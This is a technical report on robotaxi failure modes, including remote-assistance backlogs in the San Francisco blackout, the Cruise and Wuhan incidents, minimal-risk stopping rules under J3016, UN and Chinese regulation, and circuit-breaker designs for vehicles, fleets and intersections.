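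Something else must have caused the shortage. Requests may have come in a burst around 5 pm, each may have taken much longer than a minute, or most assistants may have lacked the right certification or been busy with other cities. Waymo has not published how many requests it received or how many assistants were on duty that evening, and its figure of 70 dates from two months later.

The lower rate of crossings also makes a self-feeding loop more plausible. If 800 cars together met 24 dark signals a minute, each car met one about every 33 minutes. If it asked for help at 40 per cent of them, it made a request about every 83 minutes. A stopped car would therefore keep very few of its own requests out of the queue, and even slight blocking of other cars would add more requests than that.

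Smith's speculation that requests were poorly sorted would fit a shortage of this kind. He also speculated that the cars might have lost their wireless connection, but Waymo's account of a backlog makes a complete loss unlikely. That account does not show how well the company sorted its requests. According to SFCTA, Waymo said at the March hearing that it was creating a triage-type system for prioritising operational problems, which is at least consistent with Smith's suspicion about sorting.

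Images from that Saturday showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, and Smith has experienced this himself. A quarter of the 42 incidents in the city's records involved several automated cars, and Waymo's filing lists waiting behind another stationary vehicle as one possible reason for the stops it counted. This evidence supports the first half of the loop, in which one stopped car holds up another, but it is unknown whether the second car then sent its own request for help.

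Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". The timeline partly supports him. Waymo kept carrying passengers for almost an hour after requests for help surged, while a serious backlog forms within ten minutes in the model.

### Cars that ran out of charge on 4 July 2026

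On 4 July 2026, crowds leaving a fireworks display at the Golden Gate Bridge met unplanned road closures. ALT 98.7's *4th Of July Gridlock Causes Self-Driving Cars To Die* (2026), relaying NBC News, reports that at least a dozen Waymo cars were stationary, and that some of them ran out of power and had to be towed. KQED (2026) says that more than 30 got stuck in the only parking area for the show and blocked it for hours. Trock's *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (2026) reports that bystanders saw cars sit still for as long as 20 minutes, and that Waymo's staff and the fire department took several hours to clear them.

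Twenty minutes in the jam would not drain a well-charged battery. If a stationary car uses 3 kilowatts for its computers, sensors and air conditioning, it consumes 1 kilowatt-hour in that time. That is roughly 1 per cent of the battery capacity of a Jaguar I-PACE, the model in many of the videos. The cars that ran out of charge must have started with little or spent much longer in the jam.

Nobody has reported that remote assistants were short of time that night, so the blackout model may not apply. But the gridlock shows how a delay can change the kind of help a car needs. A car with charge left may need only a few seconds of advice, but one with an empty battery needs a tow truck, which has to get through the same jam. Until the truck arrives, the stranded car holds up others that are also losing charge. An operator could weaken this loop by sending cars with low batteries away before a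 large event ends.

### What each request bought

Before reducing the number of requests, an operator has to know what they were for. Waymo introduced its confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment. According to its filing, they were meant to avoid "inappropriately proceeding through an intersection". For example, a car might mistake a working red light for a dark one and drive through it after stopping. The cars did not need the checks to avoid crossing traffic from moment to moment, because they handle braking and evasion themselves.

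The value of a human check depends on how common dark traffic signals are. Suppose one signal in 1,000 is dark on a normal day, and the software mistakes one working signal in 10,000 for a dark one. About one in 11 apparently dark signals is then a mistake, so a human check is worth a short wait. In a blackout where half the signals are dark, only about one in 10,000 is a mistake. Each check is then far less likely to prevent an error, and the checks cause the longest queue.

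This is the best argument for Waymo's software change. The company can now flag a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context, so they request help less often. In the model, the backlog disappears if cars request help at 25 per cent of dark signals instead of 40 per cent.

The change removes some protection. Police officers directed traffic at some junctions that Saturday, and a person may interpret an officer's gestures better than the software does. If a region is marked by mistake, or stays marked after the power returns, cars would also be too likely to treat a working signal as dark. KQED reports Waymo's statement that its cars made the 7,000 crossings without incident, but a human checked some of those crossings, so the record does not show how safe the cars are without that check.

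### Sorting the queue and adding people

Even with the same number of requests and assistants, the backlog depends on the order in which requests are answered. Suppose a fifth of the waiting cars cause all the blocking and the rest stand harmlessly at the kerb. If assistants answer in order of arrival, the simple equation gives a backlog of 630 after ten minutes. If they answer the blocking cars first, there are few enough to free almost at once, and the backlog grows to only about 370, nearly all of it harmless.

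The blocking cars are difficult to identify. A car's cameras can show that another vehicle has stopped behind it, but may not show an ambulance three streets away. The city's emergency and fire departments asked for their "avoid the area" alerts to feed directly into Waymo's software, but Waymo would not commit to this at the March hearing. From July 2026, a state law also required companies to connect first responders to a person within 30 seconds. A fast response helps prioritize requests only if the person who answers can move the blocking car's request to the front of the queue.

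Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). In the model, this would take 107 assistants instead of 70, and the extra 37 would have little to do on most days. Increasing the number to only 90 still helps, as the backlog levels off at about 255 cars instead of 420. The gain is limited because every car the assistants free drives on to another dark signal and may ask for help again.

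Spare staff also have to arrive quickly and hold the right certification. Waymo told the supervisors that it can add assistants as demand rises and has improved its staffing for major incidents, but gave no numbers. The company now gets an alert when dark-signal requests suddenly rise, which should at least shorten the delay.

Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, told Senator Markey in its reply that it tracks how busy its assistants are and can call in more, move work to another centre or reduce the number of cars available to passengers. In the model, parking 275 of the 800 cars early does as much to prevent a queue as hiring 37 assistants. Otherwise, the same number of cars would end up stopped at junctions. The operator needs enough legal kerb space and must decide to park the cars before traffic jams form, and parking them leaves passengers without transport in an emergency. The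 Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* reports that Waymo reduced its fleet ahead of a storm, but that one car still blocked a flooded junction and another broke down.

Neighbouring cars often need the same answer. If three cars are waiting at a junction and an assistant confirms for one of them that the signal is dark, that answers part of the question for all three. If every request could cover three cars, the model's 107 requests a minute would fall to 36. Each car must still check for itself whether the way is clear, because that changes from moment to moment.

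Handling cars as a group also helps when they block one another. An assistant who sees only the last car in a line cannot free it by telling it to go. To free the cars in the right order, as Smith suggests, the assistant needs to see the whole street. Software could work out that order with the arrows that CoSafe uses to find deadlocks, starting with the stopped car that no other car is blocking. But instructing cars as a group risks a common-cause failure, because one mistaken instruction could send every car in the group the wrong way.

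## Stopping as the default response to failure

A driverless car usually stops when its software fails or nobody answers its request for help. Engineers have relied on stopping for decades in factory machinery, where it works well, but a car stopped in traffic can become a hazard for everyone behind it.

### How industrial machines stop

A press or a saw injures people mainly by moving, so stopping it removes most of the danger. Once stopped, the machine needs no working sensor or program to stay at rest, because its motor does not start without current.

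IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories:

- Category 0 cuts power to the moving parts at once, so they coast to rest or a mechanical brake stops them.
- Category 1 brakes the machine under control and then cuts the power.
- Category 2 brakes the machine under control and leaves the power on.

A heavy saw blade may keep spinning for many seconds after its power is cut, so a Category 1 stop can make it safe sooner. A robot arm that has to hold its position between tasks may need Category 2. For an emergency stop, the standard allows only Category 0 or Category 1, because a machine that still has power can move again. Resetting the emergency button must not restart the machine, and someone has to give a separate start command.

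### Why a car in traffic is different

On a level road, a car travelling at 30 metres per second can roll for about 2 kilometres after its motor loses power. If the same power cut disabled a driverless car's electric steering and brakes, it could not steer or brake as it rolled. A car therefore needs power to stop safely, which rules out anything like Category 0.

Traffic keeps arriving behind a stopped car, whereas a fence can keep people away from a factory press. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 120 metres to stop from a motorway speed of 30 metres per second, and 37 metres from a city speed of 14 (about 50 km/h). If drivers can see the stopped car only from 80 metres away, they have room to stop at the city speed but not at the motorway speed. Even if nobody hits the car, it may block an ambulance, as happened in the San Francisco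 blackout.

### From a fault to a minimal risk condition

Under J3016, a car can reach a minimal risk condition by stopping in its current path or by making a longer manoeuvre that takes it out of traffic. Either way, it has to detect the fault, choose where to stop, carry out the manoeuvre and notify people.

A common way to detect a fault is a heartbeat, a short signal that the main computer sends many times a second. If the signal stops, a second computer takes over. The car can monitor its radio link in the same way, but the link needs a longer time limit. At 14 metres per second, a car travels 7 metres in half a second and 140 metres in ten seconds, so ten seconds without a working computer would be disastrous. Losing the link for that long should be harmless if the car can drive itself, and a shorter limit might make it stop whenever it enters an underpass.

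The choice of where to stop depends on what still works. The times below are illustrative.

| Choice | Braking | Steering | Sensing | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in lane | One controlled stop | Enough to follow the lane | The lane ahead, or a recent record of it | About 7 seconds, braking gently from 14 m/s |
| Pull over | Repeated adjustments of speed, then a stop | Enough to change lanes | Ahead, beside and behind | Perhaps 30 seconds |
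| Drive on to a safe place | Nearly normal | Nearly normal | Nearly complete, plus the car's position on a map | 200 seconds for 2 km at 10 m/s |

In each case, the car also needs some power afterwards for its parking brake, hazard lights and doors.

Even a stop in lane may need steering. Suppose a car enters a bend with a radius of 200 metres at 14 metres per second, and its steering fails with the wheels straight. If it brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, it travels 49 metres and ends up about 6 metres off its path, well outside its lane. If it brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it ends up only about 0.7 metres off its path, but the car behind has much less time to react.

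A car that can only stop in its lane is close to fail-safe. A car that can pull over or drive on after a failure must be fail-operational, with a backup for the brakes, steering, computer and power supply. If each of two braking systems fails on one trip in 10,000, and the failures are independent, both fail on one trip in 100 million. If 1 per cent of failures disable both systems because of a common cause, such as a shared power supply, both fail on about one trip in a million, or 100 times as often.

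While the car carries out the manoeuvre, it has to keep checking which of its systems still work, because a second fault may force it to stop sooner than planned. It then has to notify its passengers, the operator and sometimes the emergency services of what has happened. If the original fault was a lost connection, a call for help over the same connection will fail too.

### The Cruise car that stopped and then moved

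On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, struck her and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), reaching 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

Exponent, an engineering firm working for Cruise, published its analysis of the crash in January 2024. It found that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, after which the car was supposed to clear the lane. If the software had classified it as a frontal impact, the car would have stayed put. A camera on the left side recorded the woman's legs, but the software did not keep track of her. The car stopped because it detected abnormal wheel movement, still without recognising that a person was under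 it.

Cruise's software chose to move the car out of the lane after misjudging the crash. That response is sensible after a minor scrape, and human drivers do it too. In IEC 60204-1 terms, the first stop left the power on, and the car could move again without anyone's permission. A rule modelled on the emergency stop would have kept it still until a person had checked around and under it.

Under such a rule, every minor contact would leave a car blocking the road until someone responded. That may be why two Waymo cars stayed in a San Francisco dead end in December 2025. Still, a few minutes of blocked traffic is acceptable when the software has lost track of someone the car has just hit.

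California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023 and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how their software responded after a collision. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### The Wuhan stoppage

In Wuhan, the danger came from robotaxis that stayed where they had stopped. The cars belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu. *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption* (Zhang, 2026) reports that traffic police began receiving calls about stationary cars at about 8.57 pm on 31 March 2026. Some cars had stopped on elevated ring roads. According to *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), some passengers could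 have opened the doors but were afraid to get out because vehicles were passing on both sides.

One passenger, a Mr Lu, was on an elevated road with lorries passing on either side, and his calls for help failed. HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？*, a Hong Kong report that relays his account, says the car drove itself to the shoulder at around 10 pm, about an hour before police and an Apollo Go driver arrived. The car could therefore steer, brake and find the shoulder by around 10 pm. If it could have done so from the start, stopping in the lane was physically unnecessary and a bad choice by the software. It is unclear from his account whether the car acted alone or only after its connection returned.

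The number of cars that stopped is uncertain. The Los Angeles Times attributes a figure of more than 100 to the police statement, but the wording HK01 reproduces mentions only "multiple" cars. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, a Reuters report, attributes the figure of "at least 100" to a traffic officer in a news video. Estimates of the local fleet differ even more. Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* gives more than 1,000 cars, while *萝卜快跑故障后 传官方停发自动驾驶新牌照* (2026), from the Hong Kong news site 星岛头条, gives about 400. If 100 cars stopped, that was between about a tenth and a quarter of the fleet.

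The police described the cause only as a "system failure" and called that finding preliminary. They reported no injuries and said all passengers had left the cars safely. More specific details come only from the press, which has two main explanations.

The first explanation is a lost connection. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, states that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk strategy" of stopping on the spot, and mentions several rear-end collisions. Customer service staff told passengers that night that the network was at fault, which fits this explanation, though the staff may have had little information.

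The other explanation is a mistaken command. NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照*, a Taiwanese report citing Nikkei Asia and Reuters, describes a preliminary finding that Baidu engineers gave moving cars an unauthorised order to stop and collect data. Carscoops (2026) attributes this claim to one unnamed source and puts the number of stopped cars at about 200.

Neither explanation has official confirmation. On 2 April, Wuhan's transport bureau promised to publish its findings, and NOWnews reported that a final report was due by the end of May. But FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), published on 5 September, reports that Baidu had still not disclosed the specific cause or what it had changed.

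The two explanations call for different remedies. If the cars lost their connection, they need to be able to leave the road without it. If engineers ordered them to stop, the connection was working, and the company needs to limit who can send such a command and how many cars it can reach. In both cases, a single event affected many cars because they shared a system.

Apollo Go suspended its Wuhan service the next day. The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), which cites unnamed people familiar with the matter, reports that China also stopped issuing new licences for Level 4 vehicles. 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reports that the service had returned in three Wuhan districts by 3 August. According to FintecDaily, the company updated its terms on 18 August to list network faults and interrupted communication among the risks that passengers accept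 when they book, but the drivers behind a stopped car have not agreed to those terms.

### Why 100 stops at once are worse than 100 separate stops

The Korean newspaper article *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태* (김, 2026) relays an analysis by the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr and local media. They argue that stopping may be the right response for a single car, but becomes a new danger to the city's traffic when dozens of cars do it together.

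Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars on the road, each car stops in traffic once every 1,000 hours on average, and a crew clears it in half an hour. An average of 0.5 cars are then stopped in the road at any moment. If the cars fail independently, five or more are stopped at once about 0.02 per cent of the time, and the chance of 100 at once is effectively zero.

Suppose instead that no car fails independently, but one common fault stops 100 of them every 100 hours. Each car still stops once every 1,000 hours on average, so the two fleets would look equally reliable if we compared only their failure rates per car.

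A fault shared by all the cars also takes longer to clear. If the operator has 20 crews, 100 cars that stop at different times block the road for a total of 50 car-hours. If all 100 stop together, the crews need five rounds to clear them, so the last cars wait two and a half hours and the total rises to 150 car-hours. The real total would probably be higher, because the crews have to drive through the traffic jams the stopped cars have caused, and other drivers may find the detours blocked too.

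Backup equipment prevents this only if it avoids the shared fault. A second mobile network helps if a phone mast breaks, but not if the operator's servers fail. A car is better protected if it stores the maps and software it needs to reach a safe place by itself. It should usually be able to find kerb space. FintecDaily gives the Wuhan service area as 3,000 square kilometres, or 30 square kilometres for each of 100 stopped cars, although cars on an elevated road would first have to reach an exit or a shoulder.

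### Whether "minimal risk" needs a lower limit

For four years, Smith has argued that J3016 should set a minimum standard for the minimal risk condition. The definition requires a stop that reduces risk, but not by any particular amount. A company can therefore claim that its car reaches a minimal risk condition even if the car stops in a busy lane it could have left.

Smith connects this to the requirement that a Level 4 car reach such a condition by itself. He accepts that a car is Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches such a condition while waiting for remote assistance. If it pauses in an active lane in a way that a human driver would not, he thinks Level 3 is arguably the better label, presumably because the car then depends on a person to complete its response. Level 3 is an imperfect fit, since the fallback user at that level takes over the driving and a remote assistant only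 gives advice. But Smith does identify a weakness, which is that a company can claim the higher level without building the equipment needed to leave the lane.

The case for leaving the choice to developers is that the safest stop depends on the fault. A car that has lost its side sensors should not change lanes, and one with failing brakes should not drive another 2 kilometres. The Cruise crash shows the danger of a strict duty to clear the road. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, summarises draft guidance for the new United Nations rules that supports this approach. Under the guidance, the stopping process is expected to vary with the situation and the car's capabilities. Acceptable outcomes include stopping in lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking spot.

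A minimum standard could allow for these differences by comparing stopping with what the car could still do safely. The car could stop in an active lane only when every available way of leaving the lane was riskier, and it would have to move once that changed. To enforce this, a regulator would need the car's records of which parts were working and what the software had detected. The standard would apply to each car individually, so an operator would need a separate limit on how many cars a single fault could leave stopped in the road.

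Leaving the choice to developers also works only if regulators learn about bad choices. In an April 2026 note on the draft UN rules, SAE pointed out that if a car reached the required condition in an unsafe place, the company would not have to report a failure to reach that condition. The draft did not define an unsafe place. Conflicts with other road users on the way to the stop would not count as such a failure either. On that reading, a pull-over like Cruise's could count as a success because the car eventually stopped, although the company would presumably have to report the injury separately.

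### What the new rules require when a car loses its connection

凤凰网科技 reports that Chinese officials completed the approval draft of a mandatory national standard on 16 June 2026. Under the draft, when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, the car's own system must carry out a reasonable control strategy and may not leave the problem to the remote assistant.

China published the standard on 30 July 2026 as GB 44721-2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It covers passenger and goods vehicles with Level 3 or Level 4 systems, and applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028. Until then, companies can run existing vehicle types without meeting it, unless local authorities require more. The description of the rule on lost communication comes from the June draft, so the published wording may differ.

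If an automatic stop in lane counts as "reasonable", a car could satisfy the rule by doing what the Wuhan cars did. The published standard for Level 3 systems goes further and requires the ability to change lanes on the way to a minimal risk condition when the driver fails to take over. A rule about lost communication would also not have prevented the Wuhan stoppage if a command from Baidu's engineers caused it.

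The UN rules take a more general approach. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted them in June. GlobalAutoRegs lists the two texts as Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, gives the date as 24 June. It explains that countries have to write the global technical regulation into their own law, while the UN Regulation lets one country approve a type of vehicle and others recognise the approval.

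Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* predicted that the rules would take effect about a month after adoption. That seems too early for Regulation No. 185, because new UN Regulations normally have a six-month notification period. For example, the UN adopted its regulation on automated lane keeping in June 2020, and it took effect the following January. January 2027 is therefore more likely.

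Under the UN rules, a system must be at least as safe as a competent human driver. AUTOCRYPT explains that if a system relies on a fallback user who is missing or does not respond, it must bring the car to a "mitigated risk condition". The proposed text in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats remote intervention as support for a system that continues to perform the whole driving task. The system should therefore still be able to drive if it loses the remote link and the advice that comes through it.

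The comparison with a competent driver might not provide the minimum standard that Smith wants. AUTOCRYPT describes the test in terms of preventing foreseeable deaths and injuries, so a hundred stationary cars that delay a city for hours without hurting anyone might pass it, even though a person whose phone loses its signal does not stop on a ring road.

The UN rules also leave much of the judgement to the approval process. They rely more on a company's safety management, its written safety case and monitoring on the road than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to a record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*. A developer whose cars stop when they lose contact would have to defend that choice in its safety case, and the approving authority would have to ask what happens when all the cars lose contact at once.

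## Circuit breakers for vehicles, fleets and intersections

A car that stops by default reacts to its own failure, usually regardless of how many others are stopping. An automatic circuit breaker can act earlier and on a larger scale. It can brake one car, close a junction or keep part of a fleet off the road. Its designers must choose what it measures, when it acts and how traffic restarts, and a poor choice can make the breaker itself disrupt traffic.

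### The parts of a circuit breaker

A complete circuit breaker has a measured quantity, a limit, an action, a holding time and a reset. A person has to reset a household breaker, but many other breakers reset themselves after testing whether the fault has gone.

Programmers use breakers to stop one failed computer from bringing down others. Fowler (2014), in *Circuit Breaker*, explains that a program that calls an unresponsive computer has to wait until a time limit expires. If many calls wait like this, the calling program runs out of resources and fails too, and the failure spreads to whatever depends on it. The breaker is a piece of code that every call passes through. Its states take their names from electrical circuits, in which current flows only when the circuit is closed:

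- Closed: calls go through, and the breaker counts failures. A success sets the count back to zero.
- Open: after a set number of failures, five in Fowler's example, the breaker rejects every call at once. This spares the caller the wait and takes load off the struggling computer.
- Half-open: after a holding time, the breaker lets a trial call through. If the call succeeds, the breaker closes. If it fails, the holding time starts again.

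Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern* describes a stricter reset, in which the breaker closes only after several successes in a row and a single failure reopens it. Fowler describes another version, in which calls wait in a queue and the breaker opens when the queue is full. A fleet could use the same kind of breaker on its queue for remote assistants.

Stock exchanges apply circuit breakers to human behaviour. In the United States, trading halts for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 share index falls 7 per cent, halts again at 13 per cent, and ends for the day at 20 per cent. On 9 March 2020, the market reached the first limit in less than five minutes, according to Fortune's *wall street circuit breakers explained* (2020). The pause is meant to give traders time to think. Trading then resumes without a trial, and if prices keep falling, the next limit stops it again.

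*Stock market circuit breakers*, a US guide for investors, describes a permitted price band for individual shares that moves with each share's average price over the previous five minutes. Trading pauses only if the price reaches the edge of the band and stays there for 15 seconds, so a momentary error does not trip the breaker.

### Emergency braking and a simpler backup driver

The most familiar automatic breaker in a car is automatic emergency braking. A camera, a radar or both measure the distance to an obstacle and how fast the car is closing on it. The system divides the distance by the closing speed to get the time to collision, and brakes when that time falls below a limit.

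The time-to-collision limit that triggers automatic braking has to rise with speed. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 12 metres to stop from 14 metres per second, so it must begin braking at least 0.9 seconds before it would hit a stationary obstacle. From 30 metres per second it needs 56 metres, or 1.9 seconds. On wet roads the limit must be longer still. But a driver with two seconds left may be about to steer around the obstacle, so a longer limit also causes more unnecessary braking.

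Because emergency braking has no holding time, the software that drove the car into danger can resume driving as soon as the braking ends. Simplex, a design that the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, can withhold control from that software for longer. It pairs a complex controller, which drives in normal conditions, with a simple one, which might only brake the car in its lane. Engineers can prove that the simple controller will avoid a crash if it takes over in any of a known set of situations, called the safe region. A monitor checks many times a second whether the car is still inside that region, and switches to the simple controller before the car leaves it.

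Suppose a car follows another, both at 30 metres per second. The lead car can brake at 8 metres per second squared, the simple controller brakes at 6, and the switch takes 0.3 seconds. The smallest safe gap is then

30 × 0.3 + 30² / (2 × 6) − 30² / (2 × 8) ≈ 28 metres

The minimum safe gap depends on the two cars' braking distances and on how far the following car travels during the switch from the complex controller to the simple one. While the actual gap is larger, a mistake by the complex controller need not cause a crash, because the simple controller can still stop the car in time. The monitor needs a little more margin in case the complex controller is accelerating when it loses control. This design spares engineers from having to prove anything about the complex controller, which may be a neural network that nobody can fully check.

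The proof depends on its assumptions about the road. If the lead car hits a stationary lorry, it stops faster than brakes could stop it, and a 28-metre gap is too short. But very cautious assumptions can make the monitor too restrictive. The connected cars with a 0.45-second time gap drive only 18.5 metres apart, so this monitor would never let their complex controllers drive. If the simple controller could brake as hard as the lead car, 9 metres would be enough and the monitor would not intervene.

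### Braking for nothing

In May 2026, Hyundai recalled 421,078 cars and pickups because their camera software could make the emergency brakes act too early. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316* (2026), filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, attributes this to conservative tuning. Hyundai had received 376 reports, including four in which a car following closely had hit the Hyundai from behind, allegedly injuring four people. The cautious braking put the car behind at risk, as a courteous slowdown can.

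A wrong limit shared by every car can take a long time to fix. Hyundai began investigating in January 2025, reproduced the early braking that June and decided on the recall 11 months later.

NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) covers about 250,000 Daimler trucks that may brake for objects that are not there. The agency reviewed 347 reports, of which 24 involved a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a fatality, and it began a fuller engineering analysis in October 2025. Daimler said most false activations were very short and slowed the truck by 5 mph. A rival braking system on the same truck models had a significantly lower rate of claims, so better detection can probably prevent many of these errors. Judging the brakes overall would also require a count of the crashes they prevented, which neither set of figures includes.

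Drivers can limit the harm from a false trip. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closes an inquiry covering 695,000 Teslas. Cruise control, rather than emergency braking, slowed the cars for no visible reason, typically by 10 to 20 mph within 1 to 3 seconds. The agency counted reports about 25,900 vehicles and identified no collisions. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, which nobody can do in a driverless taxi. Reports to the agency fell to 19 in 2025, but it says that closing the inquiry does not rule out a defect.

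The inquiry considered the distance to the car behind, but not the traffic further back. The false braking cut speed by 10 to 20 mph, more than the 6 mph slowdown that grew to 25 mph along the line of sedans in the test by Gunter and colleagues. But the braking was briefer, and ACC damps brief dips in speed better than slow ones, so the following cars might absorb much of it.

A new limit does not help if the measurement is wrong. Hyundai found that radar signals could reflect off the aluminium in one silver paint and make its lane-change assistant brake, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V833* (2025). A sensor can also miss a real danger, and a monitor that relies on the same sensor may miss it too (a common-cause failure).

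Tesla's cars may illustrate that risk. When the company began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone in 2021, it added software to detect degraded vision. According to NHTSA, Tesla began developing an update to this software on 28 June 2024, the day after submitting a report on a fatal crash. The timing does not prove that the detector failed in that crash. But if glare hides a vehicle while the rest of the image looks normal, a second program that checks the same image is unlikely to detect the problem.

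A second sensor of a different type gives better protection, but designers must decide what the car does when the two disagree. Suppose each sensor independently misses 1 danger in 100 and raises one false alarm every 10,000 km. If either sensor alone can trigger the brakes, the system misses only 1 danger in 10,000, but false alarms double to one every 5,000 km. If both have to agree, false alarms almost vanish, but the system misses about 2 dangers in 100.

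### A junction that stops admitting cars

In the reservation system for junctions, a computer called the intersection manager grants each car its path. Cars cross with very little space between them, so a single breakdown can cause a pile-up. *Mitigating Catastrophic Failure at Intersections of Autonomous Vehicles* (Dresner and Stone, 2008) added an emergency mode to prevent such pile-ups.

In normal operation, a car ignores the vehicles its sensors detect inside the junction, because a planned near miss looks like an imminent collision. After a crash, the manager rejects every new request. It cannot withdraw reservations it has already granted, so it also broadcasts a warning. A car outside the junction that receives the warning stays out, even if it has a reservation. A car already inside starts using its sensors again and brakes only if it is about to hit something.

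Telling every car to stop would be simpler but less safe, because cars that would otherwise have cleared the junction would stop inside it and obstruct others.

Dresner and Stone tested the emergency mode in a simulation of a busy junction, where they abruptly stopped one car at a random point. They counted any car that touched a crashed car as crashed too. The table shows the average number of crashed cars after 60 seconds, including the first.

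| Response to the crash | Six lanes | Three lanes |
|---|---|---|
| No emergency mode | 90.9 | 27.9 |
| Manager admits no more cars, but no car receives the warning | 3.23 | 2.63 |
| Manager admits no more cars, and every car receives the warning | 1.77 | 1.36 |

In the six-lane junction, refusing new cars accounts for 98 per cent of the improvement. The refusal works even if the radio fails, because a car without a reservation stays out. The warning is useful in the first three seconds, before the cars without reservations begin to stop short of the junction. The warning roughly halves the damage, which Dresner and Stone estimate by summing the squares of the cars' crash speeds.

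The comparison overstates the benefit of the emergency mode, because the 90.9 comes from cars instructed to ignore what their sensors detected. Cars that watched for obstacles throughout would have avoided some of those crashes without the manager's help. The simulation also assumes that news of the first crash reaches the manager immediately. Without the emergency mode, about 1.5 cars a second joined the six-lane pile-up on average, so a few seconds of delay could add several cars to the total.

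Even with the emergency mode, a crash in this system may involve more cars than an ordinary one. If it involves 3.23 cars instead of one, the system has to prevent 69 per cent of crashes to keep the number of damaged cars the same. Dresner and Stone expect it to do better, citing a report that attributes more than 95 per cent of accidents to driver error. The 95 per cent figure doesn't account for any new errors that the software introduces.

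Cars already inside the junction remain at risk. Au, Fok and colleagues (2012), in *Evasion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles at Intersections*, point out that two cars may swerve into each other while avoiding a third, or find no free space to swerve into. Their intersection manager therefore plans evasive manoeuvres before it lets a car in. It simulates failures from a list, such as a burst tyre, a stuck accelerator or a loss of power, at each moment of the car's crossing. For each failure, it looks for a plan that tells every nearby car whether to stop and which way to steer. If it finds a plan for every failure, it reserves the space those plans need as well as the car's normal path; otherwise it doesn't let the car in.

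The extra reservations must reduce how many cars can cross at once, and there is still no plan for failures outside the list. Au and colleagues note that guaranteeing protection against every failure would probably mean admitting one car at a time.

Dresner and Stone left the reset to later work. Researchers at Arizona State University have since developed a manager that restores normal operation after the faulty car has left or been removed. They injected 500 faults into 20 simulated hours of traffic. According to ASU News' *Smart transportation systems need to reckon with rogues* (2020), 110 of those faults could have caused a crash, but none did. If the 110 cases were a random sample, that result would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3 per cent.

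### Halting a fleet in time

In the simple version of the backlog model, 107 requests for help arrive each minute, 70 assistants answer 70 of them, and each waiting car blocks others and so causes another request every ten minutes. If a breaker halves the arrivals to 53, the assistants can answer about 17 more requests a minute than arrive. But 167 waiting cars generate about 17 extra requests a minute, so halving the arrivals clears the queue only if the breaker trips within 3.7 minutes, before the backlog reaches 167 cars.

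Acting later requires a deeper cut.

| Minutes since the surge began | Cars waiting | New requests must fall below | Cut needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81 | 62 a minute | 42% |
| 4 | 180 | 52 a minute | 51% |
| 6 | 301 | 40 a minute | 63% |
| 8 | 449 | 25 a minute | 77% |
| 10 | 630 | 7 a minute | 93% |

After about 10.7 minutes, 700 cars are waiting and together generate 70 requests a minute. By then, stopping all requests from dark signals would no longer clear the queue.

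The breaker's threshold also has to account for how long the cut takes to work. If the breaker trips at 50 waiting cars and the cut takes effect immediately, the queue clears in less than four minutes. If the cut takes two minutes to work, the queue first grows to 142 cars and then needs about 19 minutes to clear. With that delay, the highest safe threshold is 70 waiting cars, well below 167.

How quickly requests fall depends on what the operator does. Halting new trips is the mildest step, because passengers already in a car still reach their destination. But if every car is on a 20-minute trip and the start times are evenly staggered, only half the trips will have ended after ten minutes. If a breaker halted new trips once 50 cars were waiting, the backlog would still climb to about 440 before shrinking, even if every car parked as soon as its trip ended.

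Closing the affected area to new arrivals keeps other cars from reaching dark signals, but does nothing about the cars already inside. Sending those cars to the kerb is the fastest response, but it leaves passengers short of their destination. An operator could combine these steps by parking empty cars at once, routing occupied cars around the area where possible, and letting the rest finish their trips.

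In San Francisco, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to its depots in waves.

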